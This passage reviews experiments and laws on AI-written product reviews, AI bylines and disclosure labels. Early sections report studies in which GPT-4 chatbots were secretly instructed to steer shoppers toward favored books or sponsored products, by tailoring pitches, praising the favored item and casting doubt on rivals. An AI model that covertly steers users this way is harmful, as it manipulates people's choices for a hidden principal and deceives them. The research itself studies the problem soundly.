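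Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had tried a simpler version in January 2024, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024). They analyzed the choices of 528 people in the UK who spent up to ten minutes discussing two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, with a GPT-4 assistant. The assistant favored the first book for half of them and the second for the rest. Participants then chose which book they would want to buy, though they did not receive it.

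Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of participants would have switched books if the assistant had favored the other one. This figure compares two groups steered in opposite directions. If the assistant influenced both groups equally, it changed the choices of about 18% of people in each, compared with a neutral assistant. The persuading chatbot's 34-point effect comes from steering people in only one direction, so the comparable figure is the 18%, and the chatbot's effect is nearly twice as large.

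About 61% of participants correctly said that the assistant was steering them, far more than in the later experiment. They had several advantages: the instructions told them the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, there were only two books to watch, and a correct answer could earn them £2. Yet even those who noticed the steering were more likely to choose the book the assistant favored.

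### Why a chatbot is not a review

Unlike a written review, a chatbot can adjust its argument as it learns about the reader. One participant in Werner and colleagues' study said they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant, which had instructions to promote *Norwegian Wood*, said that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy. It then asked whether the reader enjoyed venturing outside their usual genres. When the reader said yes, it praised their adventurous spirit and gave that as a reason to choose *Norwegian Wood*.

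The chatbot also controlled how participants saw the competing books. Salvi and colleagues found that the persuading version's messages spent 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an alternative. It nearly always praised the sponsored book enthusiastically, and often added warnings or doubts about the others. Those doubts were the strongest predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book, followed by perfunctory descriptions of the alternatives and then by tailoring the pitch to the reader. These are correlations, because the models determined when each tactic was used, and the chatbot may have given more warnings to hesitant readers. A seller who plants reviews has no comparable control over how readers see rival products. The seller would have to plant attacks on every competing product, and honest reviews of those products would still be there to contradict them.

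Participants knew they were talking to a machine, but the covert version hid its motive. Its results therefore do not show what happens when readers mistake an AI-written review for a customer's. To measure how much of the 34-point effect would remain in a static review, researchers would need another group to read the chatbot's sales pitch as fixed text beside ordinary descriptions of the other books. Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Werner and colleagues included such a group.

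## Same words, different stated author: what being told, or suspecting, does

The experiments with slanted summaries and chatbots changed the text people read. When an experiment keeps the text the same and changes only the stated author, any drop in ratings among readers who see an AI byline is caused by the byline rather than the quality of the writing.

For the same reason, such an experiment cannot show whether AI text persuades better or worse than human text. Researchers can measure both things at once by crossing the real author with the stated one. Some participants read human reviews and others read AI versions, and in each case half see a customer's byline and half see an AI byline. If *R*(text, byline) is the average rating in a group, then

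effect of the words = *R*(AI, customer) − *R*(human, customer)

effect of the byline on AI text = *R*(AI, AI) − *R*(AI, customer)

A seller who plants an AI-written review puts a customer's name on it. The effect of the words therefore shows whether the seller loses anything by using a model instead of a paid writer, and the effect of the byline shows how much the seller gains by hiding the model. Comparing AI text labeled as AI with human text labeled as human combines the two effects, so it can't show how much each contributes.

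### Reviews with true and false bylines

Knight and colleagues used the crossed design in the first of three experiments. They picked 25 Yelp reviews that their detector had not flagged and gave each to ChatGPT with the prompt "Please rewrite the following survey in your voice", where "survey" apparently meant "review". Each of 292 participants read two reviews, shown with a photo and a star rating, and was told either that ChatGPT had written them or that "the customer herself" had. They then rated the reviews on seven-point scales. The table shows how many points the ratings differed from those for human-written reviews attributed to the customer.

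| Real author | Stated author | Persuasive | Useful | Authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | ChatGPT | −1.06 | −1.54 | −2.53 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | −0.40 | −0.64 | −1.77 |
| ChatGPT | Customer | +0.26 | +0.14 | −0.13 |

The last row is the closest to a planted AI review. Participants who thought a customer had written ChatGPT's versions found those versions about as persuasive as the originals. The difference was 0.26 points (standard error 0.21), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.66. Knight and colleagues conclude that actual AI use had no effect, but the interval is also consistent with a small disadvantage or a moderate advantage. The result applies only to phrasing, because ChatGPT was rewriting a real customer's account and did not have to invent a meal or decide what to say about it.

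The AI byline had a larger effect. It lowered the persuasiveness of the human reviews by 1.06 points and that of ChatGPT's versions by 0.65 points. The 0.65 is the difference between the same ChatGPT texts with a customer's byline and with the AI byline. The table gives 0.40 for ChatGPT's versions, but that figure compares them with human reviews, so it combines the effects of the wording and the byline. The same subtraction shows that the AI byline lowered the authenticity of ChatGPT's versions by 1.64 points, compared with 2.53 for the human reviews.

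Oddly, the largest penalties in the experiment fell on human reviews falsely attributed to AI, rather than on AI reviews correctly labeled. Perhaps a customer's slang and family details look absurd when ChatGPT is supposed to have written them, while ChatGPT's own prose fits the byline. Whatever the reason, these penalties are a better guide to how much a false accusation hurts an honest customer than to how much an AI-written review loses when readers learn that AI wrote it.

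### What a verified experience changes

An AI byline could put readers off a review because they dislike machine writing in general, or because they conclude that the review isn't based on a real meal. Knight and colleagues tried to separate these reactions in their second experiment. All 587 participants read human-written reviews and were told that the author was a customer, ChatGPT, or a customer whose text ChatGPT had edited. Half were also told that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience".

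Without the verification, the ChatGPT byline lowered persuasiveness by 0.88 points and authenticity by 1.35. The drop in persuasiveness is close to the first experiment's, but the drop in authenticity is only about half as large, a difference too large to be due to chance. The same byline on the same kind of text can evidently have quite different effects in different samples. Reviews that ChatGPT had supposedly only edited lost 0.71 points of authenticity, about half as much as those it had supposedly written, but 0.70 points of persuasiveness, which is nearly as much.

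In the main results, verification almost removed the penalty. But those results exclude participants who saw the verification and did not believe it, which removed 86 ratings, about 15% of those in the verified groups. Knight and colleagues planned the exclusion in advance, not to suit the data. It still undoes the random assignment, because the ChatGPT byline itself gives people a reason to doubt the experience, and excluding doubters removes the people the byline affected most. The appendix gives the results for everyone. The table shows persuasiveness, again as differences from an unverified review with a customer's byline.

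| Stated author | Not verified | Verified, doubters dropped | Verified, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0 | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Customer, edited by ChatGPT | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| ChatGPT | −0.88 | −0.06 | −0.46 |

With all participants included, verified ChatGPT reviews still scored 0.46 points lower on persuasiveness than unverified customer reviews, but that comparison changes both the byline and the verification. Among verified reviews alone, those with the ChatGPT byline scored 0.18 points lower on persuasiveness, which could be due to chance, and 0.69 points lower on authenticity, which is unlikely to be. The persuasiveness gap is smaller among verified reviews partly because verified customer reviews scored 0.29 points lower than unverified ones, for no obvious reason.

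Verification therefore helped, but readers still cared who the author was. The result supports the idea that people discount AI reviews largely because they suspect the experience is invented. A planted review avoids that suspicion by claiming to describe a customer's experience, and a purchase badge would make that claim more believable. Most of the Amazon reviews that Pangram flagged as AI-written had a purchase badge.

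### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people?

Every participant in these two experiments saw a byline, so the gap between the bylines could arise because "ChatGPT" lowers a review's standing, because "the customer herself" raises it, or for both reasons. To find out which, researchers need a third group that reads the text with no stated author.

*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared short advertisements for five products, such as an air fryer and an electric bike, and messages for five public campaigns, written by four kinds of author. These were ten professional writers from a large consulting firm, OpenAI's GPT-4, a writer working from GPT-4's draft, and GPT-4 working from a writer's draft. The researchers randomly assigned 1,203 people to one kind of author and one of three levels of information. Some people were told nothing about AI, some knew the true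 author of each text, and some knew only that it could be any of the four kinds.

Naming the human experts raised interest in the advertised products by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the texts by 0.09 points. Naming GPT-4 as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points, well within the range of chance. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favor humans and do not penalize AI. They report one exception, GPT-4's campaign messages, which were slightly less convincing with the label (4.88) than without it (5.07).

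The evidence that a human label raises ratings is weaker than it looks. The test of that label implies a standard error of only 0.03 for the difference in satisfaction, but another test in the same paper, with groups of the same size, has a standard error of about 0.064. With the larger figure, the 0.09-point rise in satisfaction could easily be chance. Each person also rated ten texts, which makes the true uncertainty larger still. The same problem may affect the 0.26-point rise in product interest.

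Film synopses show a similar pattern. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024) trained BART, a small language model from 2019, to invent a synopsis from a film's title. They mixed 30 of its synopses with 30 that people had written for real but obscure films. Sixty-eight business students rated how much each synopsis made them want to see the film, from 0 to 4. One version of the study hid who wrote each synopsis, another revealed it, and a third attributed every synopsis to AI, including the human ones.

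| What readers knew | BART's synopses | Human synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Some were by a computer, but not which | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| The true author of each | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| All were by AI (half of them falsely) | 1.68 | 1.54 |

When readers were told who wrote each synopsis, BART's lead disappeared, mostly because ratings of the human synopses rose by 0.17 points. Ratings of BART's fell by 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Readers who thought AI had written every synopsis wanted to see the films more, whoever had actually written them. Marco and colleagues suggest that some readers were impressed by what they took to be a machine's work. But different students took part in each version, and there were so few of them that one group may have just liked films more or tended to give higher ratings.

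Both studies suggest that part of the gap between human and AI bylines comes from readers favoring text credited to a person, rather than penalizing text credited to AI. This distinction makes little practical difference for planted reviews. Shoppers normally assume that a customer wrote a review, so an AI text posted under a customer's name gets any advantage a human byline brings. The distinction matters more for labeled reviews, because an AI label may hurt a review less than the gap suggests.

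### Stories, poems and health warnings

Among studies that keep the text the same and change only the stated author, the largest group uses fiction and poetry. In an early experiment, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, had 1,383 Americans read a ChatGPT story, telling some that ChatGPT had written it and others that an author had. The byline made no significant difference to ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. In a second experiment, with 1,342 people and ChatGPT poems, the AI byline lowered all three ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, mostly for poems in the first person.

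Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes the team's later series of sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, in which the null result for stories did not hold. The AI byline lowered ratings whether the text was a poem or a story, in the first person or the third, about people or about aliens. Neither reading about AI's abilities beforehand nor giving the program a name and a gender reliably reduced this effect. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. On a score of 5, that is about 0.3 points.

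The penalty on reviews in Knight and colleagues' experiments is around three times as large. Readers can enjoy a story knowing it is invented, but a restaurant review is worthless if nobody ate the meal. Perceived authenticity was also the strongest factor in explaining the lower ratings in the series, which fits the large drops in authenticity for reviews. This is a correlation, since nobody randomly varied how authentic people found a text. When authorship was mixed, readers of fiction judged a person who used AI as a tool as harshly as AI alone, while readers of reviews were somewhat kinder to an AI-edited text.

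Text that makes no claim to personal experience seems to lose less from an AI label. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) showed 142 young adults 30 messages warning against vaping. People wrote 15 of them as tweets, and an open model called Bloom wrote the other 15. Half the participants saw true labels and half saw none. On a five-point scale of how well the messages discouraged vaping, the AI messages averaged 4.31 without labels and 4.23 with them, while the tweets averaged 4.18 and 4.21. Labels significantly narrowed the gap, but neither change was significant on its own, and the AI messages still scored at least as well as the tweets.

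Participants also ranked all 30 messages from best to worst. The AI messages ranked slightly higher than the tweets in both groups, and labels did not significantly change this. Lim and Schmälzle thought that ranking 30 messages might be too tiring, so in a follow-up with 183 adults they asked participants to pick the best five instead. Among people with average attitudes to AI, labels cut the expected number of AI messages in the five from about 2.6 to 2.1, a statistically significant drop. Labels may therefore affect which messages people prefer as well as what they say about them. The rankings in the first study may have been too noisy to show an effect of that size.

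### Suspicion when nobody names an author

Shopping sites don't label reviews as AI-written, so readers who discount a review for that reason have to suspect it themselves. Suspecting that AI wrote a review may affect readers differently from being told so. Knight and colleagues studied suspicion in their third experiment, in which 286 people each read six Yelp reviews with no stated author. The reviews came from a set of 50, half of which the detector ZeroGPT had flagged as AI-written. Participants rated each review, then estimated how much of it AI had written.

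Flagged reviews scored 0.18 points lower than unflagged ones on authenticity and 0.15 lower on persuasiveness, though the difference in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. Participants could barely tell which reviews the detector had flagged. The published figures imply that they thought AI had written most of the text in about 32% of flagged reviews and 25% of unflagged ones. The flagged reviews they suspected scored 0.89 points lower than unflagged reviews on authenticity and 0.36 lower on persuasiveness. The flagged reviews they did not suspect scored about the same as unflagged reviews.

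Knight and colleagues take this as a sign that suspicion lowers ratings, but low ratings could also produce suspicion. The study did not randomly assign suspicion, and participants gave their ratings before they estimated AI's share. Someone who had just called a review insincere might well then say that a machine wrote it. The comparison group also includes all unflagged reviews, suspected or not. Comparing suspected flagged reviews with suspected unflagged ones would show whether readers who have doubts rate AI text lower than human text. After the first review, participants also knew the AI question was coming, so they probably read the other five with it in mind.

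Zhang and Gosline came closer to testing suspicion with random assignment. Some participants knew only that AI might have been involved, so they could suspect any text but not be sure. They were less satisfied with the professionals' texts than participants who had heard nothing about AI (4.80 against 4.93), and their interest in the products those texts advertised was 0.10 points lower. The differences are small, and the doubts about the paper's standard errors apply to them too, but they are in the direction we would expect if general suspicion harms honest writers.

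Readers seem to penalize texts they suspect are AI-written only when they are trying to tell human and machine writing apart. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles that humans had written. Participants who believed the set was a mixture put less trust in the profiles they suspected were AI-written. Those told that AI had written every profile showed no such penalty, and neither did the business students who thought AI had written every synopsis.

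*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no difference in perceived trustworthiness or transparency between human-written posts and unlabeled AI-altered ones, with narrow confidence intervals. Almost all participants (96%) said they judged posts by their content, which the AI had mostly left unchanged. Those who said they looked for posts that "sounded like AI" did rate the altered posts lower. However, participants were only slightly better than chance at spotting altered posts, so they often misapplied this penalty.

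### Fewer votes on Yelp and Amazon

Knight and colleagues also looked for a penalty in the votes real readers gave reviews, which are "useful" votes on Yelp and "helpful" votes on Amazon. After ChatGPT's release, flagged Yelp reviews had 0.165 SDs fewer useful votes than unflagged ones, after adjusting for length, star rating and similar features. That is a gap of about 0.9 votes, against an average of 1.3 per review. On Amazon the gap was 0.142 SDs, or about 4.6 votes, against an average of 6.5.

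Much of these large gaps may reflect the reviews' age, since newer reviews have had less time to collect votes. The comparison is between flagged reviews from after ChatGPT's release and unflagged reviews of any date, some of which, on Amazon, go back to the 1990s. Flagged Amazon reviews from before the release had more votes than unflagged ones, and flagged reviews from after it had fewer, a pattern that age alone could produce. Knight and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

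Their better analysis follows about 4,800 Yelp reviewers who posted both before and after the release, and allows for the overall change in votes between the two periods. When the share of a reviewer's reviews flagged as AI-written rose by one SD, their useful votes fell by 0.065 SDs. Reviewers who later used AI, according to the detector, had not been getting fewer votes beforehand. On Amazon, with fewer than 1,300 reviewers, the estimated drop was 0.033 SDs, and the true effect could be zero.

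This is reasonable evidence that something about AI-like reviews earns fewer votes on Yelp, but it does not establish that suspicion is the cause. A reviewer who starts using ChatGPT may also be losing interest and visiting less popular restaurants, or ChatGPT may write duller reviews. The first experiment is some evidence against the second explanation, because readers who believed a customer had written ChatGPT's versions found them as useful as the originals. But ChatGPT based each of those versions on a real customer's review, and a Yelp user might give it only a few words. Also, more than half of the Yelp reviews that the detector flagged may have been human-written.

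Knight and colleagues also found the drop in votes only among reviewers without Yelp's "Elite" badge, which the site awards to prolific, well-regarded reviewers. They suggest that the badge reassures readers that a review is not fake. But in the simpler comparison, the drop was larger for Elite reviewers (0.203 SDs against 0.091). Their explanation is that the weaker Elite reviewers are the ones who use AI. That may be right, but the evidence that badges help then depends on which analysis one believes.

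Their boldest estimate is that readers who could perfectly recognize AI text would rate it one SD less useful. To get this, they divided the effect on Yelp by 0.068, because participants in the third experiment suspected flagged reviews only 6.8 percentage points more often than others. The division is valid only if AI text loses votes solely because readers suspect it, which is the point in question. It also mixes units, because the Yelp figure is for a one-SD rise in a reviewer's share of flagged reviews, while the 6.8 points are the difference between a flagged review and an unflagged one.

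Votes also don't measure purchases, since most people who read a review never vote on it, and a diner can act on a review without marking it useful. Votes could still affect purchases indirectly, because both sites choose which reviews to feature partly by popularity. If a few suspicious readers withhold their votes, fewer people may see the review, including people who would have believed it.

### When readers accuse a book

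Dibia's study of Amazon bestsellers gives more reason to doubt that readers suspect AI first and form a low opinion second. The 38 critical reviews that accused a book of being AI-written complained more than other critical reviews about shallow content (by 0.90 SDs) and poor presentation (by 0.78 SDs). About 68% of them gave one star, compared with 50% of the rest. Two of the accusations were against books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so those readers cannot have detected its writing and were using AI to explain why they disliked the book.

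Among reviews that complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Some of that gap may be justified, since books about AI may be more likely to contain AI text. In other cases, readers had solid evidence. Reviewers of one gardening guide said that its author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants.

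Dibia found no sign that the accusations hurt sales. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the others. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, even though half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews accused it of AI authorship. But the study includes only books that had made a bestseller list. It would miss any book that suspicion had kept off the lists, so it cannot rule out that accusations reduce sales. The suspicion here is also about the product itself, whereas a shopper who thinks AI wrote a review of a vacuum cleaner has no particular reason to think worse of the vacuum cleaner.

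### From the text to the item

Someone who finds a review unpersuasive should give it less weight, which moves their choice back towards what it would have been without the review. That should make them less likely to watch a film if the review praised it, and more likely if the review attacked it. The byline experiments on reviews do not report results separately for praise and criticism, so their average penalties on reviews cannot show whether choices would move towards or away from the item reviewed.

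Knight and colleagues collected data that could test the link. In their first two experiments, they asked participants how willing they were to buy the reviewed product and whether the review had convinced them. They don't report the answers to either question, even in the appendix. Those answers might show a clear effect or none at all, and we can't tell which from the ratings of the text.

In related studies, naming the author affected readers' views of the item less, or less certainly, than their views of the text. Naming a human expert raised interest in the advertised product, but naming AI had no consistent effect. Telling readers that BART had written the text did not significantly reduce their wish to see the films it described. Neither study gave participants a stake in their answers, but one by Abel, of Bowdoin College, did. Its 654 participants read part of a short story and said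 how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. People who thought AI had written the story rated it significantly lower, yet they spent as long reading it and offered as much to finish it as people who thought a human had written it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

Abel's result suggests that a lower rating does not necessarily mean a lost customer. This may not extend to reviews, because a reader halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, whereas a review is useful only if it is true. The car-site experiment in *When AI Disclosure Backfires* measured real purchases under different labels, but its texts were summaries and did not pretend to be written by customers.

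Even if the penalty carries over in full to the item reviewed, it reduces a planted review's effect only among readers who suspect AI wrote it. In the invented *Salt Road* experiment, the planted AI text raised the thriller's share by 15 points under a customer's byline and by 8 under an AI byline. Assuming that suspecting AI has the same effect as being told, the average gain would fall from 15 points to 12.8 if 32% of readers suspected the review, as in Knight and colleagues' third experiment. It would fall to 14.7 if only 4.4% did, the rate at which Dibia's critical reviewers voiced a suspicion unprompted.

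## What disclosure rules and labels can do in practice

A disclosure label would let every reader know that AI wrote a review, which only some readers now suspect. It can protect shoppers from planted reviews only if someone attaches it to those reviews, and most of the relevant law does not require that. Governments have mainly banned false reviews, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Rules that require labels on AI text are newer, and most of them do not cover an ordinary customer's review.

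### The US ban on false reviews

The FTC's rule took effect on October 21, 2024. It forbids businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience. A restaurant owner breaks the rule by having a chatbot write reviews from invented diners, whether they praise the owner's restaurant or criticize a rival's, because the ban on writing false reviews covers reviews of any business. A firm also breaks the rule if it buys reviews of its own products that it knew or should have known were false. The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the rule has no requirements specific to AI but applies to AI-generated reviews.

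According to FTC staff, ordinary consumers cannot be liable under the rule for what their reviews say or leave out, although someone who writes fake reviews as a business can be. A customer who really bought a vacuum cleaner can therefore have a model write the whole review without disclosing it. The rule requires disclosure only from company insiders, such as a manager who reviews the firm's own products. They must reveal their connection to the firm, but not what software they used.

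The rule also places few duties on review sites. A site that merely hosts reviews is not liable for false ones and has no duty to investigate them, even if it invites customers to post or averages their star ratings. Amazon and several trade associations had asked the agency to spell out this exemption.

The penalties are large compared with the cost of AI text. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $53,088, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. If a court counted each fake review as one violation, the penalty for 100 reviews could reach $5.3 million, while a model could write all 100 for less than a cent. But courts decide how to count violations and may set much lower penalties.

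The FTC took its first public action under the rule in December 2025, more than a year after the rule took effect, when it sent a set of warning letters. The letter template (FTC, 2025) gives recipients five business days to describe how they will comply. Inside Privacy reports that the government has since filed a complaint against a company called Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties under the rule. The rule matters in such cases because it lets the agency go straight to federal court and ask for penalties, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

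The largest recent settlement over reviews had little to do with AI. In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that it misled customers about reviews, shipping times and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability, but the order bars it from suppressing negative reviews.

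The FTC has dropped its main case against a maker of AI writing tools. It sued Rytr, whose service could generate reviews, in September 2024 and settled that year. In December 2025 it set the settlement aside on the grounds that Rytr's alleged conduct did not break the law, according to Inside Privacy. The FTC's order also cites a White House plan that required it to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". For now, the legal risk falls mainly on businesses that write, sell or buy false reviews.

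### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 6, 2025. A review is fake under the Act if it purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. A review that a model wrote from a person's honest account is therefore lawful and needs no label. Unlike the US rule, the Act requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fake reviews.

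EU consumer law forbids traders to submit or commission false reviews, or to claim that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. Article 50 of the AI Act, a separate law, covers labels. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can read. Organizations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

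A product review, such as one of a toaster, hardly fits that description, and the duty to disclose does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The machine-readable mark also does little for shoppers, because they cannot see it and because someone has usually copied the AI-written reviews they read from a chatbot and pasted them into a form. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 50, but the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to add the marks.

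China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, go furthest. AI services must add hidden marks to their output, and in many cases visible labels too. Platforms must look for the marks, and users who post AI-generated content must declare it. The declaration rule appears to cover ordinary customers who post AI-written reviews, but it is less clear whether it applies when a customer wrote the review and a model only corrected the grammar.

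| Law | Seller's false AI-written review | Honest customer's AI-written review |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on reviews | Banned | Allowed without a label |
| UK consumer act | Banned | Allowed without a label |
| EU consumer law | Banned | Allowed without a label |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Visible label probably not required | Visible label not required |
| China's labeling measures | Label required | Label apparently required |

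The platforms' policies differ more on honest AI use. Yelp wants reviewers to write their own text, while Amazon and Trustpilot accept AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience, according to ABC News. Under either approach, shoppers get no label identifying AI-assisted reviews.

### Clicks, pledges and shares

Most of the byline experiments measured people's opinions of a text. A few studies of labels have recorded what people did, and their results differ even in the direction of the effect.

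In *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, He, Huang and Meng advertised a shampoo on the Chinese social network Weibo in June and July 2023. A company's employees wrote some of the advertisements, ChatGPT wrote others, and both contributed to the rest. The researchers posted some of the texts written wholly or partly by ChatGPT both with and without an opening line that credited ChatGPT, alone or together with humans. They paid Weibo to show each post about 48,000 times.

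Without labels, all three kinds of advertisement drew a response about 0.25% of the time. Crediting ChatGPT and humans together raised responses by 30.6%, and crediting ChatGPT alone raised them by 48.1%. The ChatGPT-only credit added about 60 responses per post (95% confidence interval roughly 44 to 77), so chance is not a plausible explanation for that increase.

A response could be a click, a like, a comment or a new follower, and most of the increase came from people clicking to read the full text. The researchers think the label mainly attracted attention. ChatGPT was still a novelty in mid-2023, so the same label might attract much less attention today. The researchers did not measure purchases, and they had only 46 posts crediting ChatGPT and 36 crediting both, because Weibo banned such labels several days into the experiment.

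In a companion survey, 1,055 people scored advertisements written by humans, by ChatGPT, and by both together, side by side. Accurate labels raised scores by 2.96% for ChatGPT's ads, 4.17% for human ads, and 5.26% for joint ones. The ChatGPT-only label was no longer the most effective when people had a reason to read everything.

On Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects that do not exist yet, disclosure seems to have driven supporters away. The site began requiring creators to disclose AI use in August 2023. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared the change in funding for projects that used AI with the change for other projects over the same period. Relative to the others, AI projects raised 39.8% less money and had 23.9% fewer backers. These figures suggest that the average backer also pledged about a fifth less.

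This method removes the effect of anything that affected all projects equally, such as a weak economy, but not of changes that affected only AI projects, such as growing hostility to AI art. Wang and Liang also identified AI projects by searching for keywords. Some creators presumably used AI without mentioning it before the policy and had to mention it afterwards, so the two periods may contain different sorts of AI project. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but disclosure may not account for all of it.

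Labeling a review as AI-written could also have a much smaller effect. AI use on Kickstarter is often part of the product, as when AI drew the pictures for a board game, while an AI label on a review gives no information about the item reviewed.

The wording of the disclosure mattered on Kickstarter. Projects lost more if AI had done more of the work, and less if the creator's description of its role was specific and seemed sincere. Very upbeat disclosures increased the losses. Wang and Liang found the same patterns in four online experiments on willingness to pledge. Those experiments compared different versions of a disclosure, so they support the findings about wording but not the 39.8% drop.

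Labels can also affect people's beliefs more than their intentions. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images. Across two experiments, labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and people's stated likelihood of sharing the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

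Those averages combine several kinds of label. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SDs but sharing by only 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08. The sharing result was similar in the second experiment. The plain label may therefore have had no effect on sharing, or one too small for the experiments to detect. In the first experiment, labels describing an image as altered, manipulated or false did reduce sharing. The largest drop in belief, 0.34 SDs, came from a label in the second experiment that combined a notice that AI had generated the image with a warning that it could mislead people.

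People share things they find funny or outrageous without believing them, so sharing is an imperfect stand-in for buying. Still, the difference between labels suggests that a shop might achieve more by warning that a review may not come from a real customer than by naming the software that wrote it. Wittenberg and colleagues tested only images that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading, so a warning was always deserved, whereas many of the labeled reviews on a shopping site would be honest.

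### Labels on the wrong reviews

Sellers who plant reviews have no reason to label them. Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews and AI wrote 100 of them, 70 for honest customers and 30 for sellers. If the site asks reviewers to declare AI use and 80% of the honest customers comply, 56 reviews will carry a label, all from honest customers. A shopper who distrusts labeled reviews will then discount only honest ones.

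The site could use detection software instead. Suppose the software catches 80% of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human ones. It would label 89 reviews, 24 of them planted. A labeled review would have a 27% chance of being planted, compared with 3% for all reviews, so the label would be useful to shoppers. But 65 of the 89 labels would be on honest reviews, and detectors may do worse than this on the very short reviews common on shopping sites.

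Labeling text as AI-generated can make readers trust it less even when it is true or written by a person. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, with similar drops for true and false headlines. The ratings combined perceived accuracy with willingness to share, and the drop was clearer for accuracy. Ratings of human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison.

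A label that read "False" lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much. Altay and Gilardi conclude that platforms should label false AI content as false. That works for a news story that someone can check, but a shop can rarely prove that a reviewer did not enjoy a product.

Labeling only some AI text could also make the rest look more trustworthy. Earlier research on fact-checking found this "implied truth effect" when only some false stories carried warnings, and people became more inclined to believe the others. Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with AI labels and found no significant sign of it. In their second experiment, participants rated unlabeled headlines 0.04 points higher when other headlines carried labels (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11).

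That is only mildly reassuring, because the label lowered ratings by just 0.11 points in the same experiment, and the data are compatible with a gain of about the same size for unlabeled text. The risk may also grow as people get used to labels, because shoppers who expect AI reviews to be marked will more easily mistake an unmarked planted review for the work of a real customer.

### Customers who only wanted help with the wording

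A customer whose first language is not English may ask a model to fix the English in a review that is entirely true. Whether a label hurts that review depends partly on what readers think the label means. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some people a definition of "AI-generated". The label had no significant effect on ratings when people were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. It lowered ratings by about as much when they got no definition, so people apparently assume the most extensive use of AI unless told otherwise.

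A more specific label, such as "customer's own account, wording edited by AI", might therefore protect honest reviewers. The Kickstarter results also support specific disclosures. But reviews may be harder to protect than news, because readers in Knight and colleagues' second experiment found a review nearly as unpersuasive when told that ChatGPT had edited it as when told that ChatGPT had written it. The definitions that worked for headlines also came with an assurance that a journalist had been in charge, and a shop cannot offer a similar assurance about an anonymous customer without checking.

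Who attaches the label may also matter. *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* (Villanova, 2026) describes experiments on health-care providers' replies to patients' reviews. People generally could not tell AI replies from human ones, but they were less satisfied with a reply when they knew AI had written it. They reacted more negatively when the review platform disclosed the use of AI than when the provider did. This was mainly true of people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, who may have thought the provider had been hiding something.

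If readers treat customers the same way, an honest reviewer would do better to declare AI use than to be caught by the platform. But a reviewer who is unlikely to be caught would do better still to say nothing. If a label makes honest reviewers less credible, they have a reason to stop disclosing AI use, and voluntary disclosure could become less common over time. None of these studies followed reviewers to see whether that happens.

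### Labels that readers miss or ignore

To count as clear under the FTC's rule, an insider's disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand, and readers must be able to see it without clicking a link or hovering over an icon. FTC staff would accept a disclosure in the first line of a review. Many platforms' built-in disclosure tools might not qualify, because staff warn that some produce notices that are too small, too faint or too brief. An AI label that appears only when a shopper taps an icon would fail the same test.

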